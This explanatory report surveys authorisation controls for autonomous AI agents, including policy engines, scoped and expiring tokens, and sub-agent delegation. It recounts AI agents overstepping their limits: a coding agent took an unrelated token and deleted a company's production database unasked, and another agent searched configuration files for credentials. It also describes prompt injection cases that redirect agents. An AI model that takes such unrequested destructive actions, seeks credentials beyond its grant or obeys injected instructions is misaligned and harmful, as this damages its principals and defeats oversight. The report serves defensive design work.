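# Minimum governance for autonomous AI agents and the cost of authorising each action

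## What it means to authorise an agent's action

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and calls software tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, but an agent can also send it and pay the refund, because someone has connected the model to an email service and a payment system. An action is a single tool call, with parameters filled in by the model (such as the recipient and the amount), that reads or changes something outside the model. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Security engineers use "principal" more loosely, for anything that can hold an account and make requests, so some of the literature calls the agent itself a principal.

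Governing an agent largely means deciding which of its actions may take effect and who can authorise them. Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent can read orders, email customers, issue refunds and export customer data to a file. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order, refunds the price and sends an apology. None of this requires an export. Reading the order changes nothing, but it gives the model the customer's address and whatever the customer typed. The retailer cannot unsend the email. It may be able to recover a mistaken refund with some effort, but it cannot recall a copy of its customer list once a stranger has it.

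Before the refund service pays out, it has to establish who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party is allowed what it requests (authorisation). Software usually authenticates by presenting a credential such as a token, a string of characters that works as a key. A valid token shows that the request comes from the retailer's agent, but not that the customer is owed any money.

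The retailer can give permission in advance or case by case. A standing permission is access that the retailer grants once and the agent can use for many actions, until the permission expires or someone withdraws it. If the retailer decides on Monday that the agent may issue refunds, that decision still covers the thousandth refund of the month. Per-action authorisation is a decision to allow or refuse one specific action, made before it takes effect. For example, a rule, a person or another model determines whether a £60 refund on a particular order goes through. A standing permission adds almost no time or effort to each action, but it also covers cases that nobody foresaw when it was granted. Individual checks can catch some of those cases, but they add delay, and any checker will sometimes stop a harmless refund or let a bad one through. Many arrangements fall between the two, such as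 a token that works for one hour and only for refunds under £50.

### Zero trust

The idea that each request deserves its own decision is older than AI agents. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is its standard statement. The paper argues against perimeter security, in which a company puts a firewall at the edge of its network and gives broad access to whoever has logged in behind it. An attacker who gets past the edge can then move easily from one machine to the next. Zero trust is a security design that assumes an attacker is already inside, so it verifies each request and does not grant access on the basis of network location or an earlier login.

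Rose and colleagues define the aim of zero trust as enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions". Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Rose and colleagues name reading, writing and deleting as privileges that an organisation can grant separately. By this principle, the retailer would take the export tool away from an agent that only answers complaints.

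A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which every request must pass through, carries out the decision. When the agent requests a refund, the enforcement point holds the request while the decision point compares it with the retailer's policy, then forwards or drops it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine evaluates the request, using outside information such as the security state of the requesting machine, and logs its decision. The administrator issues the credential for the session and tells the enforcement point to open or shut the connection. If the agent can reach the refund service without going through the enforcement point, the decision is not binding.

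Rose and colleagues compare an implicit trust zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed one checkpoint and counts as trusted. They want the zone to be as small as possible because an enforcement point cannot apply any policy to traffic that has already passed it.

Zero trust provides the means to authorise each action, but leaves the organisation to decide how much each decision covers. The definition refers to decisions per request, yet one of the document's seven tenets grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently" instead of directly before the transaction. Another tenet allows for fresh authorisation during a session, for instance after a set time or when someone modifies a resource, and calls for a balance between security, availability, usability and cost. The retailer could therefore follow the document and still let its agent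 issue forty refunds on one decision.

### Why agents strain the existing controls

Rose and colleagues wrote their rules for "subjects", a term that already covers applications and other non-human requesters, so an agent fits the definition. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that agents do not fit in practice. They work at Aurite AI, which builds a control system of the kind they recommend. Their paper is a design argument based on a few private pilots, and it reports no measured outcomes. The argument rests on three properties of agents.

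An instance of an agent may exist for only a single task, whereas an employee stays for years and a conventional service runs for months. If a person has to register each new instance before it can act, people will skip the step or run agents outside the system to avoid the queue. A common workaround is to lend the agent an employee's credentials, but then nobody can tell from the logs which of the two took an action.

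Agents also choose their own actions. An engineer can list the calls a fixed program makes by reading its code, but a model chooses its tools and parameters while the task is running, so policy writers can't know in advance exactly which actions they are governing. Older controls tend to be too coarse for this. A gateway that lets an agent reach the payments service does not determine which payments the agent may make.

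Finally, anyone who can call an API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) can create an agent. Few companies will have a complete list of their agents, so they have to search for them. Identity checks, policy checks and logs take effect only when an agent connects to them, and an agent that someone set up unofficially may never do so.

The claim about choice bears most directly on authorisation, but it needs qualifying. The retailer knows its agent's four tools, but it cannot list the recipients, amounts and wordings, or the order in which the agent will combine the tools. An agent with a command line and a powerful token is a much harder case, because even the list of possible operations is very long. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that checks inside the agent's own program are simpler and sufficient where the set of actions is small and fixed, the agent deals with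 no outside parties, and no third party will ever need to be convinced of what it did. The retailer's agent does not meet these conditions because it emails customers.

An agent's authority is set by how it is deployed, not by how well its model behaves. Even a perfectly well-behaved agent can therefore have more access than it should.

### Four reasons an agent with valid access does harm

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user by default to approve commands and file changes. Repeated requests make users less attentive, a problem called approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that takes over most of these approvals, and begins with the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

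One is overeager behaviour, Anthropic's term for when an agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking. The retailer's agent would show the same fault if it refunded a whole order because the customer had complained about one item.

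An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. For example, it might treat a shared resource as a test copy, or refund the wrong one of two customers with the same name.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads, and these redirect it from its principal's task. The retailer's agent reads messages from strangers all day, and one message could contain a complaint followed by an instruction to export the customer list and email it to a given address.

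The last reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. It would be unwise to build a control that relies on a developer's statement about its own products at one moment.

In each case the credential is genuine and authentication succeeds. Anthropic concludes that the defence is the same in every case, which is to block the action. This seems right for a check on actions, because the check does not need to identify a motive. The cause matters a good deal for other defences. For example, a filter that detects hostile instructions will not catch an honest mistake, because no such instructions caused it.

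### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides had something to defend, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway's service had carried out the deletion, but they largely agree on the sequence of events.

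The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage, which nobody had asked it to do. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation step. Crane says this took nine seconds.

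The deletion also erased the backups that Railway kept with the volume, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

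Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database, and Railway confirmed this in an email to Live Science, which ran the article *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had cascaded through the customer's own backups, which only appeared to be unavailable.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens, though neither disputes that this one could do far more than its purpose required. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab answers that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but that this token had access to the whole account and Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. His reply covers environments and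 resources, but he does not claim that Railway offered a token that could only change domains, which is what PocketOS needed.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote what he calls a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The confession is therefore weak evidence about what led to the deletion, and the agent's actions are better evidence. The agent searched for a key and deleted something without being asked, which is excess initiative, and it probably also made an honest mistake about what the volume contained. Neither account contains any sign of prompt injection.

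Authentication worked that afternoon, and so did authorisation, in the sense that the token carried the permission and Railway's API accepted it as it would have from any deployment script. But no component made a decision about this particular deletion. PocketOS had also written safety rules into the agent's instructions. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, so enforcement has to happen in the API and the token system.

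A per-action check was not necessarily the only remedy, or the best one. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented the loss without one. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a different fix a week later, which gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, as they already could on Railway's dashboard.

### Three meanings of "minimum"

Crane ends his account by listing what he calls the minimum safeguards that should exist before any vendor offers agents an interface with destructive powers. They include confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, narrowly scoped tokens, and backups stored away from the data they protect. Other authors propose different minimum sets, but part of the disagreement is about wording, because "minimum" has at least three meanings in this literature.

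Minimum governance can mean a set of measures from which nothing can be removed. Oswal and Cadeddu use this sense for their five "primitives": discovering which agents exist, proving their identity, deciding in advance whether to allow their actions, recording what happened in a form outsiders can verify, and tracking what each agent is made of. They argue that removing any one leaves a failure that the other four cannot address. A set that passes this test can still be expensive or incomplete, and they say that a sixth primitive may exist.

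A second use concerns the controls to build first, when money and time are short and the aim is to prevent the most harm soonest with a few measures. Crane's list is a threshold of this kind, to be reached before launch. It comes from a single incident, so three of his five items concern deletion, backups and recovery. None of the five would stop the retailer's agent from emailing out its customer list under a token that properly allows both the export and the email. Rose and colleagues similarly advise organisations to introduce zero trust one use case at a time, and expect most to run a mixture of old and new controls meanwhile.

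"Minimum" can also mean the least that a law or official guidance demands. NIST's remit includes minimum requirements for US federal information systems, but private organisations can choose whether to follow *Zero Trust Architecture*, and NIST states in its later practice guide on the subject that such guides do not describe mandatory practices. NIST is still collecting views on agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, they ask how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision. Ryan Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper, counts more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent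 Identity*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

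## Checking each action against written policy

The retailer's customer-service agent has read the complaint about the broken kettle, and its model has produced a tool call that would refund £60. The simplest check on that call is a program that compares it with rules written beforehand. No person or second model reviews the refund, and the check is deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same rules and records always gets the same answer. The retailer can test the check before launch and rerun an old decision after a complaint, but the check cannot consider anything outside the rules, the records and the request.

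### One refund, from request to payment

The agent's software sends the tool's name and parameters to the policy enforcement point, which holds the call. The system then converts the call to a standard form, because the same action can be written in several ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) shows three versions of a single email request. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third has a stray space and an extra empty field. Faramesh reduces all three to identical text and computes a hash from it, a short code that changes if the text changes. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) requires amounts of money to be written as decimal text, such as "12.50", because computers often round fractions and an attacker could exploit the rounding to get past a spending limit.

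The policy decision point now evaluates the request. In Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, a rule for the refund tool could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"customer-service",
    action == Action::"issueRefund",
    resource
)
when {
    context.amount_pence <= 10000 &&
    context.pay_to == "original_card"
};
```

The rule lets the agent refund up to £100 to the card the customer paid with. The £60 refund meets both conditions, so Cedar allows it. If the customer had asked for the money in a different bank account, and the model had filled in `"bank_transfer"` as the destination, Cedar would have refused the refund even though the amount was within the limit. No rule permits that destination, and Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, which security engineers call deny-by-default. The agent would then get an error and could pass the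 customer to a colleague.

Before the refund goes ahead, the decision point records the request and the verdict. Saha requires both to be in durable storage before the enforcement point receives its permit. If the system crashes halfway, the retailer will find an approved refund with no recorded result and can investigate.

The enforcement point then calls the refund service and reports the outcome. If the connection drops after the request has gone out, the customer may or may not have received the money. Saha forbids a retry unless the enforcement point can establish that the first attempt had no effect, since a retry could pay the customer twice. If the refund service accepts a reference number, the enforcement point can derive one from the permit, and the service can recognise a repeated request as the same refund.

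### Where each design puts the check

Faramesh runs its check as a separate service between the agent and its tools. The service evaluates the standardised action together with the policy version and a fingerprint of the relevant system state, then permits the action, refuses it or defers it to a person. For each permitted action, it signs a permit that contains the action's hash. The executor, which calls the tool, runs an action only if it has a matching permit, so the agent cannot obtain a permit for £60 and use it for £600.

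AADP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It is one person's proposal and has no official standing. Saha specifies the messages between the decision point and the enforcement point but leaves the choice of policy language open. The enforcement point can sit in a wrapper around a tool, in a gateway or in the software that supervises a container. The decision point evaluates the parameters and changing facts such as the remaining budget, the status of any human approval and whether someone has activated a kill switch. Every verdict includes a reason code, so an operator can tell whether the decision point refused an action because no rule covered it or because the amount was too high.

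In the current revision of the draft, the permit has no signature binding it to one exact action. Saha trusts the enforcement point to perform what it asked permission for, and plans to add signed permits as an extension. The draft also says that an irreversible action must never run without human approval. Saha points out that a correction cannot unsend the original message, so the rule, read strictly, would require a person to approve every apology the retailer's agent emails.

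*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) puts the check inside the agent's own program. Its software hooks into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and runs checks before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other rules stop the agent, run a corrective action or have the model re-examine its plan. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, which is the reverse of Cedar's default.

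*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules that allow or forbid it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A developer can build Progent into the agent, or a user can route the agent's traffic through it as a proxy. Unusually, a language model writes the policy for each task and revises it as the agent gathers more information. This model can make mistakes or be manipulated by a prompt injection, so Progent needs a deterministic way to limit what a revision can do.

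Progent applies a revised policy automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old policy refused. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Any revision that would allow a new call counts as an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy-writing model proposes adding those tools, which needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that recipient, and this change takes effect at once. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model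 follows this instruction and tries to add the email tool needed for forwarding, the solver classes the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

### What the measurements cover

No test has put all four designs through the same tasks. The published figures measure different things:

| System | Measurement | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Attack success | AgentDojo; GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 39.9% without the check, 1.0% with it |
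| Progent | Attack success | ASB; GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 70.3% without, 3.9% with |
| Progent | Attack success | AgentDojo; Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 version | 6.8% without, 0.5% with |
| AgentSpec | Safe tasks completed | SafeAgentBench, robot tasks; 2025 | 58.62% without, 54.26% with |
| Faramesh | Time per decision | One Apple M1 computer, 256 policies; 2026 | Median 2.24 ms; 95% within 9.61 ms |
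| AADP reference software | Time to decide and record the report | One machine; August 2026 | About 0.49 ms |

AgentDojo gives agents banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which the data they read contains hostile instructions. ASB is a similar test with ten scenarios. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The main Progent results come from runs in which the approver accepted every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing in those runs, so the fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% reflects how well a model wrote the policies. With the first policy alone, attack success was 2.5%. It reached zero when a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, and only 6% of revisions were expansions. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed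 ordinary tasks about as often as before, though slightly less often with some models.

These figures are becoming dated, since all the models in the paper are from 2025 or earlier and the later ones resisted more attacks unaided. Without any check, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, so Progent lowered the rate by about six percentage points, compared with 39 for GPT-4o. A retailer using a 2026 model should not expect a reduction as large as GPT-4o's.

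AgentSpec also reports results from past tests, but it measures the drawbacks of rules more clearly than the other papers do. With the rules on, the robot agent carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, but it completed about 7% fewer safe tasks than it did without them. In a separate test of risky code, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of cases. Their results by category add up to 333 flagged programs, including 58 that they inspected, judged harmless and let run. Roughly one interruption in six was unnecessary, even though the test was made up of risky requests. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so both results look better than they would with rules for unknown risks.

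The time figures are small, but they exclude network time. Fatmi timed the standard-form, policy-evaluation and recording steps on a single computer, and does not report attack success or task completion. Saha describes the AADP figure as an order of magnitude, not a benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec adds milliseconds of overhead.

Claims about large deployments go well beyond these tests. Fatmi presents Faramesh as fit for many agents and organisations at once, and Wang and colleagues call AgentSpec scalable. AADP allows several copies of the decision point only if they share one consistent view of budgets, approvals and the kill switch. The copies have to exchange messages to stay consistent, and a test on one machine does not measure the time this takes. Oswal and Cadeddu describe another bottleneck in their own control system, where each entry in the signed log depends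 on the one before it, so simultaneous requests have to queue. The system can return its decision first and sign the entry shortly afterwards, but an action may then take effect before its record is tamper-evident.

### Actions that avoid the check

A policy engine can check only the calls that reach it. A check around a dedicated deletion tool would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its request directly to Railway. Progent has a similar gap in proxy mode, where it cannot check tools built into the agent. AgentSpec can intercept calls to those tools, but it runs in the same program as the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement because the same team changes both the agent and its check, often in the same release and under the same deadline.

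Faramesh handles the problem at the executor. Fatmi sent 10,000 calls directly to a tool, 10,000 through a different client library and 10,000 with an old permit attached to a new action, and reports that none succeeded. The paper also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its definition means about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test set-up, so it is unclear whether any of those attempts actually ran.

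Fatmi had set up the executor in the test to require permits, but an outside service such as Railway's API accepts any valid token, with or without a Faramesh permit. The retailer would therefore have to give the payment credential only to the executor and make sure the agent cannot find another copy. Saha likewise tells organisations to verify that there is no unsupervised route to a governed action.

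A refusal can prompt an agent to look for such a route. By default, Progent explains why it blocked a call and adds "Please try other tools or arguments". This advice helps an agent finish legitimate work when every tool call is checked, but it is risky when the agent can access an unguarded token, as it could at PocketOS.

### Requests that nobody foresaw

Because a model composes each call as it goes, the people who write the rules will miss some cases. Deny-by-default blocks any action without a rule, so if the retailer forgot to write one for partial refunds, the agent cannot issue them until somebody adds it. Oswal and Cadeddu use these refusals to find missing rules. Their system lists each unknown type of action so that an operator can define it. It keeps one entry per type rather than per attempt, because a refused agent may retry in a loop and fill the list.

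AgentSpec's default has the opposite fault, since it lets a harmful action go ahead if no rule describes it. Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. For the robot tasks, its rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they were usually right when they fired but missed about three hazards in ten.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent's rule-writing model. It objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written policies, and that a hostile tool result could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver guards against the second problem if someone carefully reviews expansions of permissions, but not if the system approves them automatically. A hostile email could also stop the agent from doing its job by causing the model to remove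 a needed tool, although Shi and colleagues treat narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions.

Even a complete policy has to allow some actions that an attacker would want. Shi and colleagues left two travel attacks out of their tests because these steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, which a rule allowing hotel bookings would also allow. They also excluded attacks on what the agent writes. The retailer can restrict emails to the address on the order, but that rule would still allow a message containing another customer's details.

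### Facts missing from the request

The Cedar rule above tests the amount and the destination, both supplied by the model, but doesn't establish that the kettle was broken. A customer who invents a fault will get the refund, and so will one whose order the retailer already refunded yesterday. The decision point could look up earlier refunds in the retailer's records, but confirming that the kettle was broken requires evidence from somewhere else. The rule also examines one refund at a time, so forty refunds of £60 would each pass unless a separate limit caps the total.

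Adding an explanation to the request doesn't solve this. AADP requests include a written rationale and a label naming the source, such as a scheduler or a language model. Saha lets the decision point keep the rationale as evidence but not base its verdict on it, because a prompt-injected model may have written it. The label must not affect the verdict either, since any caller could claim to be the trusted scheduler.

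A fact can also change after the decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that approves a trading agent's order, which then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, so the enforcement point compares the order's number, 41, with the current one, 42, and rejects the order. Shajari tested the mechanism only against a simulated broker. AADP can attach a deadline to a permit, which shortens the time in which the facts can change but does not detect a change before the deadline.

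### When the policy engine is down

If the decision point stops responding, the enforcement point still has to handle the waiting refund. It fails closed if it refuses actions while the checking system is unavailable. In Fatmi's tests, all 200 trials with a timeout or an active kill switch ended in a refusal or a deferral, so Faramesh fails closed. Failing closed also means that an outage in one service stops every agent that depends on it. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this, because a control that allows every action when it breaks protects only while nothing is wrong. They add that the policy engine must then be as reliable as the most critical system it governs.

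Saha requires each organisation to choose explicitly how its system behaves during an outage, and recommends failing closed. A middle option, `fail_static`, allows a short list of low-risk actions that need no budget or approval, and saves the records for later. The retailer's agent could keep reading orders and answering questions, while refunds under a budget waited. The third option is to let every action proceed, which Saha forbids as a default. The draft also distinguishes outages from ordinary refusals. The decision point denies a request it cannot parse, but if it has lost its own database, it should not report that failure as a denial, because an operator would mistake the fault for a policy decision.

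Failing closed helps only when the system detects the failure. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified none for fifty days while its status read as ready. The status showed only that there were no errors, and a disconnected component produces none. A policy engine therefore needs a test that sends it a forbidden action and confirms that it refuses.

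### What the policy engine has to see

The engine needs information about the recipient to apply a rule about recipients. The easy design sends it every parameter, such as the address, subject and body of an email, or the customer's account and a free-text note on a refund. Another company may run the engine, and the values often end up in a log that nobody can edit, because an editable log is poor evidence. The check then creates a permanent copy of the customer data that the retailer most needs to protect.

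Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, propose a way to keep the check and withhold much of the data. They classify each field of each action:

- A value that identifies nobody, and that a rule may need, goes to the engine unchanged.
- An identifying value that a rule needs goes only as a projection, a reduced version that answers the rule's question. An email address becomes its domain, and a payee becomes `payee_known`, which is true or false.
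- A value with no use in a rule, such as a payment note, never leaves the agent's environment.

In their own reference policies, 11 of 19 fields went to the engine unchanged, six went as projections and two were not sent. The split may differ under other organisations' rules.

The log still has to show which action the engine approved, so the agent's software hashes the full parameters before reducing them, and the log stores the hash. An auditor who obtains the original refund request can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. The retailer can also reclassify a field without invalidating old entries. But anyone who holds the log can test guesses by hashing them, and the parameters of a refund, such as an order number and a round sum, may not be hard to guess.

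Projections can leak too. The first version of one projection was meant to remove record numbers from file paths, but it left the sample name `patient-record-778812` unchanged because it matched only segments made up entirely of an identifier. Oswal and Cadeddu now drop the last part of the path, which is safer but means a rule can no longer distinguish a spreadsheet from any other file in the folder. Some disclosures can't be avoided, because a rule about which outside services an agent may call needs the service's name, and the name of a specialist medical service alone reveals something about the patient.

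Deny-by-default gives no protection if an administrator reclassifies email subjects so that a rule can read them. Every later subject line then goes to the engine, with no refusal to alert anyone to the change. Oswal and Cadeddu let the customer cap what its agents will ever send, whatever the administrator changes, but the cap is off by default.

The other designs leave more of this to whoever deploys them. Saha recommends removing sensitive values from AADP's log as each entry is written. But AADP also requires the log to hold enough to re-derive every verdict, which is impossible without the value that decided it. In Progent, the model that revises the policy reads the results of tool calls as well as their parameters, so a company that uses an outside provider for that model also sends the provider the contents of the emails the agent reads.

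If the parameters are withheld, the engine cannot verify the hash it receives. A faulty or malicious agent program could hash one set of parameters and act on another. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest solving this with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the program prove that the reduced values and the hash come from the same parameters without revealing them. They have not built this, partly because such proofs require a lot of computation for operations on text and the agent is waiting for an answer.

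## Delegated permissions that are narrow and expire

A policy engine evaluates every refund separately. The retailer can instead write most of the same limits into the agent's credential, so that one decision covers every refund within those limits until the credential expires. This is delegation, in which the principal gives the agent part of its authority in a form the refund service can verify.

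### The agent's identity and its token

Much delegation on the web uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service act for a person at another. For example, a traveller can let an online calendar read the bookings in an airline account. The traveller logs in to the airline and approves the access, and the calendar receives a token that keeps working while the traveller is offline. The OpenID Connect extension adds an ID token, a digitally signed record of who logged in.

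South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend both standards to agents. Their scheme uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person who delegates. It is the same token that everyday logins use.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can hold just a unique identifier, or also a description of what the agent can and cannot do.
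- The delegation token links the two. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other tokens, the limits on the agent's actions, an expiry time and an address where a service can find out whether the person has revoked it.

To set this up, a support manager at the retailer signs in with an identity provider (a company such as Google that verifies users' identities), registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The refund service can then verify all three tokens through the provider. The service's log shows both the manager and the agent, which would not be possible if the agent had used an employee's login.

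A description of what an agent can do may matter as much as its name. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it a record that includes a video assessment. The agent makes a recommendation without processing the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

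A simplified delegation token for the retailer's agent could look like this:

```
{
  "principal":      "retailer/support-manager",
  "agent":          "customer-service-7",
  "action":         "issue_refund",
  "max_pence_each": 10000,
  "pay_to":         "original_card",
  "issued":         "14:00",
  "expires":        "14:15",
  "status_check":   "delegation-8841"
}
```

The agent can use this token to refund £60 for the kettle at 14:03. The service would reject a £140 refund, an export of customer data, or any refund at 14:16.

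Like the Cedar rule, the token limits each refund but not the total. A signed token does not change as the agent spends, so a limit on the total needs a counter somewhere else. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps one. Before each transaction, the protocol reserves the amount against both a single-transaction limit and a total, then issues a credential that works only once. Two simultaneous refunds therefore cannot both use the last £100. But this brings back per-action authorisation and loses the main advantage of a token, which is avoiding a new decision for every refund.

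South and colleagues suggest that a manager describe an agent's limits in plain language, a language model turn the description into structured rules, and the manager review the result. They would base the rules mainly on resources, such as databases and folders, because an organisation can list these. It is much harder to write a complete rule for a task like "settle complaints fairly". They concede that a reviewer may miss a translation error, and they leave testing these translations to future work. Their paper presents a design and reports no experiments.

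The limits also work only if the service that receives the token enforces them. Even if PocketOS had written "domain changes only" into a token, the restriction would have had no effect unless Railway's API recognised and enforced it.

### Narrower tokens for sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, often called a sub-agent. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a sub-agent to find out when the customer bought the kettle. The sub-agent needs to read one order and doesn't need the refund permission. The main agent can request a token for the sub-agent that covers only that order and expires at 14:05.

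As a general rule, a child token may allow only actions that its parent allows, and may not expire after the parent does. If every link in the chain follows the rule, the last agent can't have more authority than the first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, treats this as a basic requirement and cites formal proofs by Ibrahim and Li that authority narrows along the chain in their delegation scheme.

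Such a proof applies to one chain at a time. If the agent creates ten sub-agents and gives each a token for refunds up to £100, none of them exceeds its parent's limit, but together they may issue refunds ten times as fast. Revoking a token must also revoke the tokens derived from it. If the manager revokes the main agent's token but the refund service checks only the child tokens, the sub-agents can keep issuing refunds until their tokens expire.

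Chains that cross organisations are harder, because the two sides may use different names for the same things. South and colleagues give the example of a project-management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and describes in ordinary language what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a structured version that specifies read-only access to the total amount and vendor name columns of one dataset. Either the user or Alice then approves that version, and it goes into the log. Approval by Alice is weaker, because a prompt injection that had redirected Alice could also lead it to approve overly broad permissions.

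### Agents that run for months

The retailer's agent runs continuously, so it needs 96 fifteen-minute tokens a day. No manager will sign them all, especially overnight. A token that lasts a year would avoid the repeated signing, but it would also remove the benefit of expiry.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework, AgentBound, that splits an agent's permission in two. The owner first signs a standing delegation, once. It contains the agent's identity, the widest scope the agent may ever have, a schedule and a final expiry date. The standing delegation only lets the AgentBound engine create a short-lived task delegation, with a scope no wider than the original, at the start of each work cycle. The agent can't use the standing delegation itself to issue a refund or do anything else at an outside service.

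Before creating a task delegation, the engine fetches the latest version of the owner's rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution, and puts a hash of that version in the new token. If the retailer lowers its refund limit, the agent works under the lower limit from its next cycle, and the manager doesn't have to sign again.

This solves the signing problem but moves some of the risk to the engine, which can create tokens at any hour without a person present. An attacker who controls the engine can use everything in the standing delegation. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the engine or its keys. Automatic renewal also makes expiry a weaker protection against the agent itself. If a prompt injection has left a lasting instruction in the agent's memory, the engine will keep giving the agent new tokens until someone revokes the standing delegation or it expires.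 Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

### Permissions that end with the job

A fifteen-minute limit is a guess about how long the work will take. The agent may finish the kettle refund in two minutes and keep the refund permission for another thirteen. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that ends a permission when the work that justified it is over.

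In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program, which requires changing a second file. At first the agent can use only the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a rule written in advance for this situation and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, for particular operations and for this stage of the task. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and rejects any attempt to use it again. PORTICO refuses the agent's request for some packaging notes because no rule covers them.

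PORTICO changes a permission only in response to trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched itself, a recorded change of workflow stage, or a decision by an authenticated person. Model output stating that the permission is still needed, or that the work is finished, does not extend or close it. At the retailer, the equivalent would be a refund permission that opens with a complaint and closes when the case system marks the complaint as settled.

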